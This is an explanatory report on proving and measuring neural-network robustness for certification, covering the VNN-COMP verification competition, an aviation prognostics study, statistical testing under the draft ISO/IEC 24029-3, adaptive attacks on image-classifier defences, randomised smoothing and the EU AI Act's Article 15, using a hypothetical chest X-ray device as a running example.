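*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year, with 25 sets of problems. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and there were 30 sets. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. They award 10 points for a correct answer and none for an inconclusive one, and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

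On the 3,373 problems in the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 claims and found 1,182 counterexamples, which left 6% unsolved or wrong. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 and had no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets:

| Problem set | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Not solved |
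|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | about 6 min on average | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
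| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result means that an X-ray classifier with 50,176 inputs is not in itself too large to verify. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since no tool proved any claim about the much smaller road-sign networks. The changes a claim permits matter at least as much as size. Some VGG-16 claims allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all of them to.

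Another set, MetaRoom, is closer to the manufacturer's 5-degree claim because it concerns small movements of an indoor camera. The winning tool proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 claims, but the rotations are tiny, for example 0.00025 degrees. If the X-ray manufacturer had to divide its 5-degree range into slices that thin, it would need 20,000 proofs for every image. Wider slices may well work, since MetaRoom's designers chose these angles and nobody has shown them to be the limit. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a quick proof for 5 degrees.

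The shares of problems solved do not show how robust typical networks are, because the teams that propose problems choose them to be informative. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a basic method could handle. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University provides a better measure. He ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

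One of these networks labelled 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the tool also proved that the correct label would stay the same under any change of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value. When Kaulen trained a network of the same design for changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 57.2% and the share with a proof fell to 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but its share with a proof was lower, at 60.3%, and the tool ran out of time on 14% of the photographs, compared with 7% for the first network.

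A manufacturer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one with stronger proofs of robustness. Developers who cannot accept the loss of accuracy can use statistical techniques such as randomised smoothing, which work on larger networks but do not provide certainty.

### An industrial study in aviation

Aviation has gone further than most industries in studying where such proofs would fit into certification. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint study of formal methods for machine learning. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews on the ground would use the estimate to decide when to replace a bearing, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

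The network receives sensor readings from several successive moments and produces a single numerical estimate. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) expresses two main requirements mathematically: stability under small disturbances in the readings, and monotonicity, which means that the estimate must move in the expected direction as a sign of wear increases. The versions that Collins supplied to VNN-COMP disturb between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and shift the signs of wear by 5% to 20%.

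The engineers wanted these requirements to hold for every possible set of readings, but proving that directly was too demanding for the available tools, so they replaced each global requirement with local ones around the points in the test data. They then used abstract interpretation to look for proofs and simulation to look for counterexamples. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to determine how closely the local results approximate the global requirement.

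EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the main certification objectives in its machine learning guidance. It also found that the tools needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs. The competition results suggest considerable progress since then, at least for this application. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 bearing problems and agreed that 17 of the claims were false, so a manufacturer would have to retrain the networks or accept narrower claims.

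In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins similarly judged that small networks receiving a few well-defined sensor readings could reach the highest levels of assurance, but that networks processing images could not yet do so. In his example, a verification tool found that a collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. The tool also found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which its designers had not intended.

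More recent work at Collins covers the inputs between test points for a limited class of networks. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a proof fails, the method gathers more data and divides the region further. This verified an avionics function over its entire input space, but the method depends on having few inputs, each with a known range. Dividing the ranges of five inputs into ten parts each gives 100,000 regions, whereas dividing the range of each pixel in the X-ray into two gives 2<sup>50,176</sup>.

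### How a valid proof can fail in use

The device may not calculate exactly what the proof assumes. Many verification methods are based on exact real-number arithmetic, while a chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the small network, the lowest score at *e* = 0.17499 is 0.00004, so a rounding error slightly larger than that could turn "yes" into "no".

Ladner and colleagues had to account for this when they scored the competition. If a counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points and a tool that proved the opposite loses none, so two contradictory answers can both earn points. The organisers check every counterexample with the same version of the same software, which makes their verdicts repeatable but does not show what result another chip would give.

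Compressing a network for a cheaper chip can cause larger changes. With *e* = 0.17, the small network's lowest score is 0.02, so the claim is true. If coarse rounding changes the weight of 2 in the last step to 2.05, the score for the input (0.67, 0.23) becomes 0.9 − 2.05 × 0.44 = −0.002, and the proof no longer applies. The manufacturer should therefore verify the compressed network and require a score well above 0. Some tools can also allow for rounding. According to Cofer, the aviation standard then being drafted included a separate step to show that the installed software preserves the trained model's properties on its intended hardware.

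The verification tool may also be wrong. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but users usually have to trust a report that no counterexample exists. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The totals ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, a newcomer, with 94 for NeuralSAT. They include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and a late bug in the code that prepared Agate's counterexamples made many of them invalid.

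α,β-CROWN made its single error on a set of problems that its own team had designed, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches would miss them. Most problem sets have no such known counterexamples to check tools against. On one set of 200 claims about small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. But the set's designers had already removed most claims for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. The competition result therefore cannot show whether ACT made a real advance on these networks or has a bug.

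A tool can report a property as "verified" without proving it. SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a manufacturer can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong result by running two independently written tools and stating which ones it used.

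A proof can also be correct but leave out conditions that matter. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) used a method called *Mosaic* to show that a controller with very good average performance was unsafe in large parts of its input space. The cause was an unlikely wind pattern that ordinary testing had not revealed. Verification found the problem only because the model included wind. If the developers had left it out, the same method could have produced a valid proof about an aircraft in still air. A proof about the X-ray device would have the same gap if its model left out the slight twist of a leaning patient.

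Finally, the network may be stable around a wrong answer. If the correct answer for (0.5, 0.4) is "no", the proof for *e* = 0.1 is still valid, but it guarantees the wrong answer for every input in the range. Kaulen's figures avoid this by counting a photograph only if its original label is correct. Clavière avoids it by proving a limit on the error itself, which is possible when the network imitates a function that engineers can already calculate. No such function exists for collapsed lungs, so the X-ray manufacturer has to rely on radiologists' diagnoses.

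## Measuring robustness with statistical tests

Nobody has a formula for how a chest X-ray changes when the patient leans, so a formal tool has no property to prove. The manufacturer can still collect X-rays of leaning patients and count the network's errors. ISO/IEC's Part 3 draft, which covers this kind of evidence, notes that a statistical assessment captures the change implicitly through the data, without defining it formally, so the choice of images partly determines what the claim means. The draft's rules may still change before publication.

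### Five methods and three verdicts

The simplest method measures a drop in performance. For example, the manufacturer of a camera that reads road signs measures its accuracy on clear days and on rainy days by the same procedure, then subtracts the rainy-day accuracy from the clear-day accuracy. The camera counts as robust to rain if the drop is below the threshold. This method requires knowing the correct answer for every image.

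The abnormal condition can also be artificial, such as random noise added to each pixel. A single robustness figure then depends heavily on how strong the noise is, so *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) plots a network's error against noise strength and calculates a confidence interval for the error. A buyer can see from this curve whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some point.

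A targeted test changes each input in a known way and checks the response. The draft takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020. The tester swaps neighbouring letters in a text or adds a random web address, and checks that the output stays the same. The tester can also add a positive phrase to a product review and check that the software does not become much less confident that the review is positive. The result is the percentage of tests that fail. This method suits the 5-degree claim about X-rays because it compares two outputs of the same network and so needs no diagnoses.

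The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same device. Suppose tilting 200 X-rays turns 10 correct labels into wrong ones and 10 wrong labels into correct ones. Accuracy has not dropped, but 20 labels have changed, a failure rate of 10%. With a threshold of 5% for both tests, the device passes the test of accuracy but fails the test of changed labels.

Statistical reliability engineering estimates the probability that a random perturbation breaks the rule and compares it with a critical probability set in advance. It is useful when failures are rare, and one of its techniques is multilevel splitting. The tester generates, say, 1,000 perturbed versions of an image, keeps the 500 that came closest to changing the label, creates new variations of those, and repeats. Each round reaches events half as likely as the round before, so 20 rounds reach events with a probability of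 about one in a million. That takes a few tens of thousands of runs of the network, while random sampling would find only about one such event per million runs.

The draft cites a splitting method that Stefan Webb and colleagues published in 2019. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter decided against using it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees. The method estimates the probability of failure, but the tester can't say how likely the true probability is to be higher. The search may also miss a different kind of failure if the new variations all descend from one near-failure.

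The draft puts two measures of a network's uncertainty under the same heading. Shannon entropy is low when the network strongly prefers one label. Probabilities of 99% and 1% give an entropy of 0.08 bits, and 60% and 40% give 0.97 bits. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and records how much the output varies. Neither measure changes the input, and a network that gave every X-ray the same label with complete confidence would have an entropy of zero. Both measures are therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester also perturbs the input.

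Separability metrics estimate the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's decision. ISO/IEC describes a method that samples how steeply the scores change around an input, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to estimate the steepest slope. Dividing the winning label's margin by that slope gives a distance within which the label should not change.

The two-input network from the previous section shows how the estimate can go wrong. For the input (0.4, 0.5), the score is 0.9. If the tester samples only changes of up to 0.05 in each input, the score never falls by more than 2 units per unit of change, which suggests that the answer is safe up to 0.9/2 = 0.45. But the slope doubles once *x*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the answer changes at 0.275. A tester could easily sample more widely with two inputs, but with 50,176 inputs the tester can't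 know whether the samples include the steepest slope.

Curvature analysis is based on the assumption that realistic inputs form a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. The network maps this surface to a surface of outputs, and the draft treats a simpler, flatter output surface as a sign of robustness. However, a flat surface does not rule out large changes in the output, because a linear function has no curvature however steep it is. ISO/IEC cites a single paper from 2024 for the method.

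For both separability and curvature, ISO/IEC advises using the results only to compare models, not as an absolute assessment. A developer could reasonably use either to choose between two versions of a network. The word "should" makes this advice a recommendation, but the draft also gives no pass rule for either method. It therefore wouldn't support a certificate that cited a curvature score as proof of robustness.

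| Method | Result | Condition for "robust" |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in accuracy or another metric | Drop below the threshold |
| Targeted test | Percentage of failed tests | Failure rate below the threshold |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability of a violation | Probability below the critical level |
| Separability metrics | Estimated smallest harmful change | None, comparison only |
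| Curvature analysis | Curvature of the output surface | None, comparison only |

### Choosing the data

The draft distinguishes three types of dataset. A common dataset contains ordinary inputs like those the device will receive in use. The tester usually alters them with a program, for example by rotating 200 X-ray files.

Instance-level contrastive data consists of pairs that differ only in the condition of interest, such as two X-rays of the same patient, one taken upright and one leaning. These pairs would be the best evidence about leaning patients, but a second X-ray exposes the patient to radiation for no medical benefit. Manufacturers will therefore often create the second image by computer.

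Set-level contrastive data consists of two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and origin. ISO/IEC requires the condition of interest to be the main difference between them, which is hard to arrange with real data. If someone photographed the clear road signs in June and the rainy ones in November, a drop in accuracy could come from the rain, the darkness or both.

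Developers can also split their data in different ways, train a new network on each split and compare the results. The draft gives cross-validation and bootstrap resampling as examples, though it calls the estimate from cross-validation rough. These procedures show how reliable the training method is. The X-ray device contains only one of the networks that the method could produce, and that one may be better or worse than average.

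### Sampling error in a measured drop

Suppose the road-sign camera correctly reads 190 of 200 signs (95%) in clear weather and 182 of 200 different signs (91%) in rain. Its accuracy drops by 4 points, so with a threshold of 5 points, the camera counts as robust to rain under the draft's rule.

Another 400 photographs would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures how much the drop varies between samples of this size, is:

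√(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.91 × 0.09/200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from about −1 to 9 points. The data are consistent both with a camera that reads signs slightly better in rain and with one whose accuracy falls by almost twice the permitted amount.

A test this small would also often give the wrong result. A camera with a true drop of 7 points would pass about one time in five, and one with a true drop of 4 points would fail nearly four times in ten. If the measured accuracies stayed the same, the manufacturer would need about 5,000 photographs in each set to bring the top of the interval below 5 points.

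Paired images give a more precise estimate. Suppose the manufacturer has the same 200 scenes with and without rain, and the rain turns 10 correct readings into errors and 2 errors into correct readings. The drop is again 4 points, but only the 12 scenes whose results changed contribute to the uncertainty, so the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 7.3 points, which still includes 5. If the rain in the paired images is artificial, the interval estimates the drop in artificial rain, which may differ from the drop in real rain.

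In Part 1, ISO/IEC said that statistical approaches can show a certain level of confidence in their results, but the rule in the Part 3 draft compares only the measured drop with the threshold. It requires neither a minimum sample size nor a confidence interval. For performance metrics, the draft refers to ISO/IEC TS 4213. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), has a clause on significance tests, including McNemar's test, which suits paired results. But the draft's requirement concerns the choice of metric, so a manufacturer could follow it without testing for significance.

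One additional sentence in the final standard could fix this by requiring the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold. Manufacturers would then have a reason to run larger tests. Under the current wording, a mediocre product is more likely to pass by luck if the test is small. ISO lists separate SC 42 projects on reliability assessment and uncertainty quantification, but both are at an early stage.

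### What zero failures prove

A test with no failures can look like proof that a device never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The manufacturer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%.

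The rule requires tests that are independent and resemble actual use. A manufacturer that rotates the X-rays of 200 patients to 15 angles each has run 3,000 tests on only 200 patients. If no patient's label changes at any of these angles, the upper bound on the share of patients with an unstable label is about 1.5%, not 0.1%. If the manufacturer instead finds failures, retrains the network to remove them and runs the same 3,000 images again, a perfect score is little evidence of how the network will perform on new patients.

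A device with a low overall failure rate can also work badly for a particular group of patients. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that the device fails for 10% of patients with a condition that affects one in a hundred, and never for anyone else. ISO/IEC requires the tester to check each part of the domain against its own threshold. But if the 3,000 X-rays come equally from 30 hospitals, each hospital contributes only 100, and even if the device makes no errors on those, the upper bound on its failure rate at that hospital is 3%.

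The risk of error also grows with the number of checks. If a manufacturer calculates 20 independent bounds, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 64%. TS 4213 includes corrections for multiple comparisons, which make each check stricter.

### Duties from design to retirement

The draft spreads the assessment over the system's life. At the start, the organisation breaks down the conditions of use, such as weather, lighting and the state of the road for a vehicle, to specify the perturbations and how strong they may be. During development, it can also add perturbations that it discovers in field data. Any new risk needs its own threshold. During validation, the organisation tests each perturbation separately where possible, then in combination.

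Installing the network on the product's hardware can change its arithmetic. ISO/IEC recommends a statistical check that the installed version still meets the thresholds. This check covers rounding differences, which can also invalidate a proof.

Once the device is in use, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and test the network against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. For the X-ray device, measuring accuracy would require radiologists to diagnose new images. A stability check would be cheaper, because the manufacturer can rotate each new X-ray and compare the network's labels for the original and rotated images. However, if the hospital's patients have become older since the device was approved, the labels could remain stable under rotation but be wrong more often.

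If a network keeps learning, the organisation must assess the updated version on both the new and old data and record the results. These can reveal a loss of earlier abilities. In any later re-evaluation, the organisation must repeat the original validation and document how the network and its domain have changed. The draft also recommends a final assessment when the organisation retires the system, to help the designers of its successor.

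These duties are among the more useful parts of the draft, because a test before sale cannot detect later changes. But the organisation itself decides how often to test, and the draft does not specify what must happen if a device in use falls below its threshold.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

To measure adversarial robustness, the draft suggests applying an attack such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method or Projected Gradient Descent, with a fixed limit on how much it can change each input, and counting the wrong labels. If a network labels 200 X-rays correctly and the attack changes 20 of those labels, the worst-case error on those images is at least 10%. This is only a lower bound, because a better attack might also change some of the other 180 labels.

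A low figure can mean that the network is robust or that the attack does not suit it. Both named attacks use the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the score. If the X-ray device rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before the network receives the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow. It may find no errors, even though a larger permitted change would cross a rounding boundary and alter the label.

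An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If the defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can run the rounding step as usual but ignore it when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly inaccurate but often good enough. If the defence adds random changes to the image instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used these techniques on nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but no proof. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

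The results for the seven defences, without any additional protection, were:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 5% |
| Guo and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 0% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 0% |
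| Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 9% |
| Samangouei and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 55% |

Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed the better of the two other defences by training the network on adversarial examples. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues did not refute the claims made for it, but 47% is still an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attack.

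Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. *RRISE* (2026) states that defences without a guarantee remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, citing work up to 2020. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs to find only one that does.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack may be failing for the wrong reason. For example, a one-step attack may do better than one that takes many steps, or an attack may sometimes fail even with no limit on the size of the change. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the test is not conclusive, because some defences that obscure the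 gradient do not show these signs.

The Part 3 draft does not require the tester to adapt the attack to the defence. If the organisation decides in advance to accept an error rate of up to 5% under the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a device could pass simply because its preprocessing defeats that method. A certifying body would learn more by asking who designed the attack, whether they knew how the defence worked and how many steps they allowed. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

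### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness against every attack up to a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues run an existing network, called the base classifier, on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added to every pixel. They define a new system, the smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give under this noise.

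The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most likely label has a probability of at least *p*, above one half, then no change smaller than the following radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

*R* = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.99, that number is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

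The proof considers the worst-case base classifier. Among all classifiers that give the top label to 99% of the noisy copies, the one that loses the most votes under a change of size *d* has a flat boundary at right angles to that change. Its share of votes for the original label falls to Φ(2.33 − *d*/0.5), which is 63% at *d* = 1 and 50% at *d* = 1.16, where the majority can switch. Any real network that meets the 99% condition does at least as well. The proof does not depend on the network's structure, so it works for networks of any size.

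The radius measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. Spread evenly over the X-ray's 50,176 pixels, a radius of 1.16 allows only about 1.3 levels per pixel. Rotating the image by 5 degrees will usually change it far more than this radius allows. If a tenth of the pixels changed by 20 levels each, the total would be 5.6. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to geometric changes, and the X-ray manufacturer would need such a version.

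Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from the votes and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. If all *n* votes agree, the bound is α<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where α is the accepted probability of error. The 3/*n* rule comes from the same calculation, but Cohen and colleagues use a stricter α of 0.001, so the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. At that level, 688 unanimous votes are enough for a bound of 0.99, and even 100,000 give a radius of only about 3.8σ.

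*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without random sampling, argues that an error rate of up to 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires an absolute guarantee. The rate applies to each image, so among 50,000 images as many as 50 could have a false guarantee. But when the votes are unanimous, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of votes needed for the same radius. The chance of a sampling error could then easily be smaller than the chance of a bug in a formal verification tool.

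Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. According to *RRISE*, 50,000 such photographs take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and the work starts from scratch with every image. To save time, some researchers stop sampling as soon as the result is clear, while others train a second network to predict the votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that predicting the votes is faster but provides no formal guarantee.

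Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | σ | Correct on unaltered images | Correct with a guarantee at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
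| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The 49% is based on only 500 photographs, so it has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points in each direction. Later work has improved on these figures. In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could guarantee robustness on full-size ImageNet images, but LipNeXt now extends a deterministic method to networks with billions of parameters. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still says that smoothing scales to larger datasets and models and gives better results than formal verification.

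The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees for security, describes how the model is "re-construed" as a smoothed classifier, which then receives the guarantee. If the X-ray manufacturer measures a radius for the smoothed classifier but sells a device that runs the base classifier once per image, the guarantee does not apply to the device.

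A device that uses smoothing must run the network many times for each patient and will sometimes give no answer. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photograph and got no answer for 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, the share without an answer fell to 1%. An attacker can also make the system leave many more cases unanswered with a change just inside the guaranteed radius, so the hospital would need a radiologist available for those cases.

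An advantage of smoothing is that the device could calculate a radius for a new patient's X-ray, which the manufacturer never tested. A two-minute wait might be acceptable for many X-rays, but it would be too long for a car that has to read a road sign.

### How much of the input space sampling explores

The Part 3 draft says that statistical methods, unlike formal ones, are not sound but "can explore the entire input space". But its introduction describes that space as hard to explore exhaustively, and its reachability clause says that a test may miss some dangerous sequences.

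Taken literally, the statement is false for the X-ray device, because a billion tests would cover practically none of the 256<sup>50,176</sup> possible images. A random procedure can give every image some chance of selection, but for most images that chance is too small to matter.

Random noise also misses the images closest to the original. With σ = 0.5 and 50,176 pixels, almost every noisy copy is between 110 and 114 away from the original image, measured on the same scale as the radius. The chance that even one of 100,000 copies falls within 1.16 is effectively zero, yet an attacker would look there for a change that a radiologist cannot see. Smoothing can support a claim about that region because a theorem connects it to the distant samples. An ordinary noise test has no such theorem, so a perfect score does not rule out an error very close to the original.

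The 3/*n* rule does not depend on the number of input values, so 3,000 independent tests without a failure support the same 0.1% bound on the failure rate for a network with five input values as for one with 50,176. Sampling can therefore support a claim about the failure rate across an entire domain, which the local proofs for 200 X-rays cannot do. The bound applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test data, and it does not identify which inputs will fail.

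## What the EU AI Act requires and which European standards will fill it in

A manufacturer that has proved its claim for 200 X-rays and measured a failure rate on 3,000 more still needs to know whether this evidence is enough to sell the device in the European Union. Article 15 of the AI Act sets the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under a law in Annex I that requires an independent assessment. The X-ray device is high-risk for this second reason, because Annex I includes the EU's law on medical devices.

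### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The Act does not define "appropriate". Under Article 8, the manufacturer must consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the appropriate level for an X-ray device may rise as competing devices improve.

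Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology institutes. This places no duty on the manufacturer, but it shows that legislators did not consider the measurement of robustness settled.

Paragraph 3 requires the manufacturer to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the manufacturer tested the system, along with any known circumstances that could affect it. A hospital should therefore be able to find the 5-degree limit in the manual. But Article 13 does not require the manufacturer to state a domain, a set of perturbations, an expected response and a threshold, so the entry could be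 too vague to check.

Paragraph 4 contains the main rule on robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The manufacturer has to take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. The rule covers far more than whether a classifier's label stays the same when its input changes. For example, a detector that sends half an image is a fault in the environment, and the right response may be to alert a radiologist. A robustness proof for rotated images would be useful evidence for only a small part of paragraph 4.

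The same paragraph deals with systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the X-ray device often misses collapsed lungs in elderly patients, and the manufacturer later retrains it on labels the device produced. The retraining would then treat the device's mistakes as correct diagnoses. The Act calls this a feedback loop and requires developers to eliminate the risk or reduce it as far as possible.

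Paragraph 5 is about attacks. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must have measures against five threats:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
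- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting patient data from the network;
- flaws in the model.

A perturbation test doesn't cover most of these threats. For example, an attacker could poison the training data by adding a small mark to many X-rays labelled "no collapsed lung", so that the trained network gives this label to any image with the mark. Testing the network on rotated images would not reveal the problem. Neither would a proof that the network is robust to small amounts of noise, if the mark changes the pixels by more than the proof covers.

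Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate, perturbation size, sample size or confidence level. Article 9, on risk management, requires manufacturers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a very similar rule, and both leave the choice of threshold to the manufacturer.

The lack of numbers is deliberate. The European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that since 1985 EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. Nobody has yet supplied those details for robustness.

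### How the presumption of conformity works

The European Commission first asks the European standards bodies for a standard, which CEN and CENELEC write. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity".

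The presumption of conformity lets a manufacturer point to the relevant clauses of a harmonised standard instead of persuading an assessor that its own methods and thresholds amount to an "appropriate" level of robustness. Following the harmonised standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer may use ISO/IEC 24029 as evidence, but it then has to explain how that evidence shows compliance with Article 15.

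The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex, usually labelled ZA, matches clauses of the standard to articles of the law. If a robustness standard covered errors and faults but not feedback loops, the manufacturer of a device that keeps learning would need other evidence that the device meets the requirement on feedback loops. The presumption also concerns legal compliance, not the behaviour of a particular device. If a standard allowed 5% of tilted X-rays to change label, a device that failed on 4% could still be presumed to comply.

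ISO/IEC 24029 does not confer the presumption of conformity because it is not a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. European adoption alone does not change this. The European version of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is only a technical report. A European project would adopt ISO/IEC 24029-2 word for word, but the last step in its catalogue entry is the end of a review on 10 January 2023, before the international standard was published. The entry may be out of date, but Portail Qualité does not include the project in its July 2026 list of the European committee's main documents.

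Even if Europe adopted the whole 24029 series, it would probably not be enough to meet Article 15's robustness requirements. The series covers neural networks, while Article 15 applies to all high-risk AI systems, including those built from decision trees. The series also explains how to assess robustness, but paragraph 4 requires measures to achieve it.

The way the series handles thresholds is another obstacle. The European Commission intends to assess the AI standards with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. Because the Part 3 draft lets each manufacturer choose and justify its own threshold, an assessor would have no common figure to apply.

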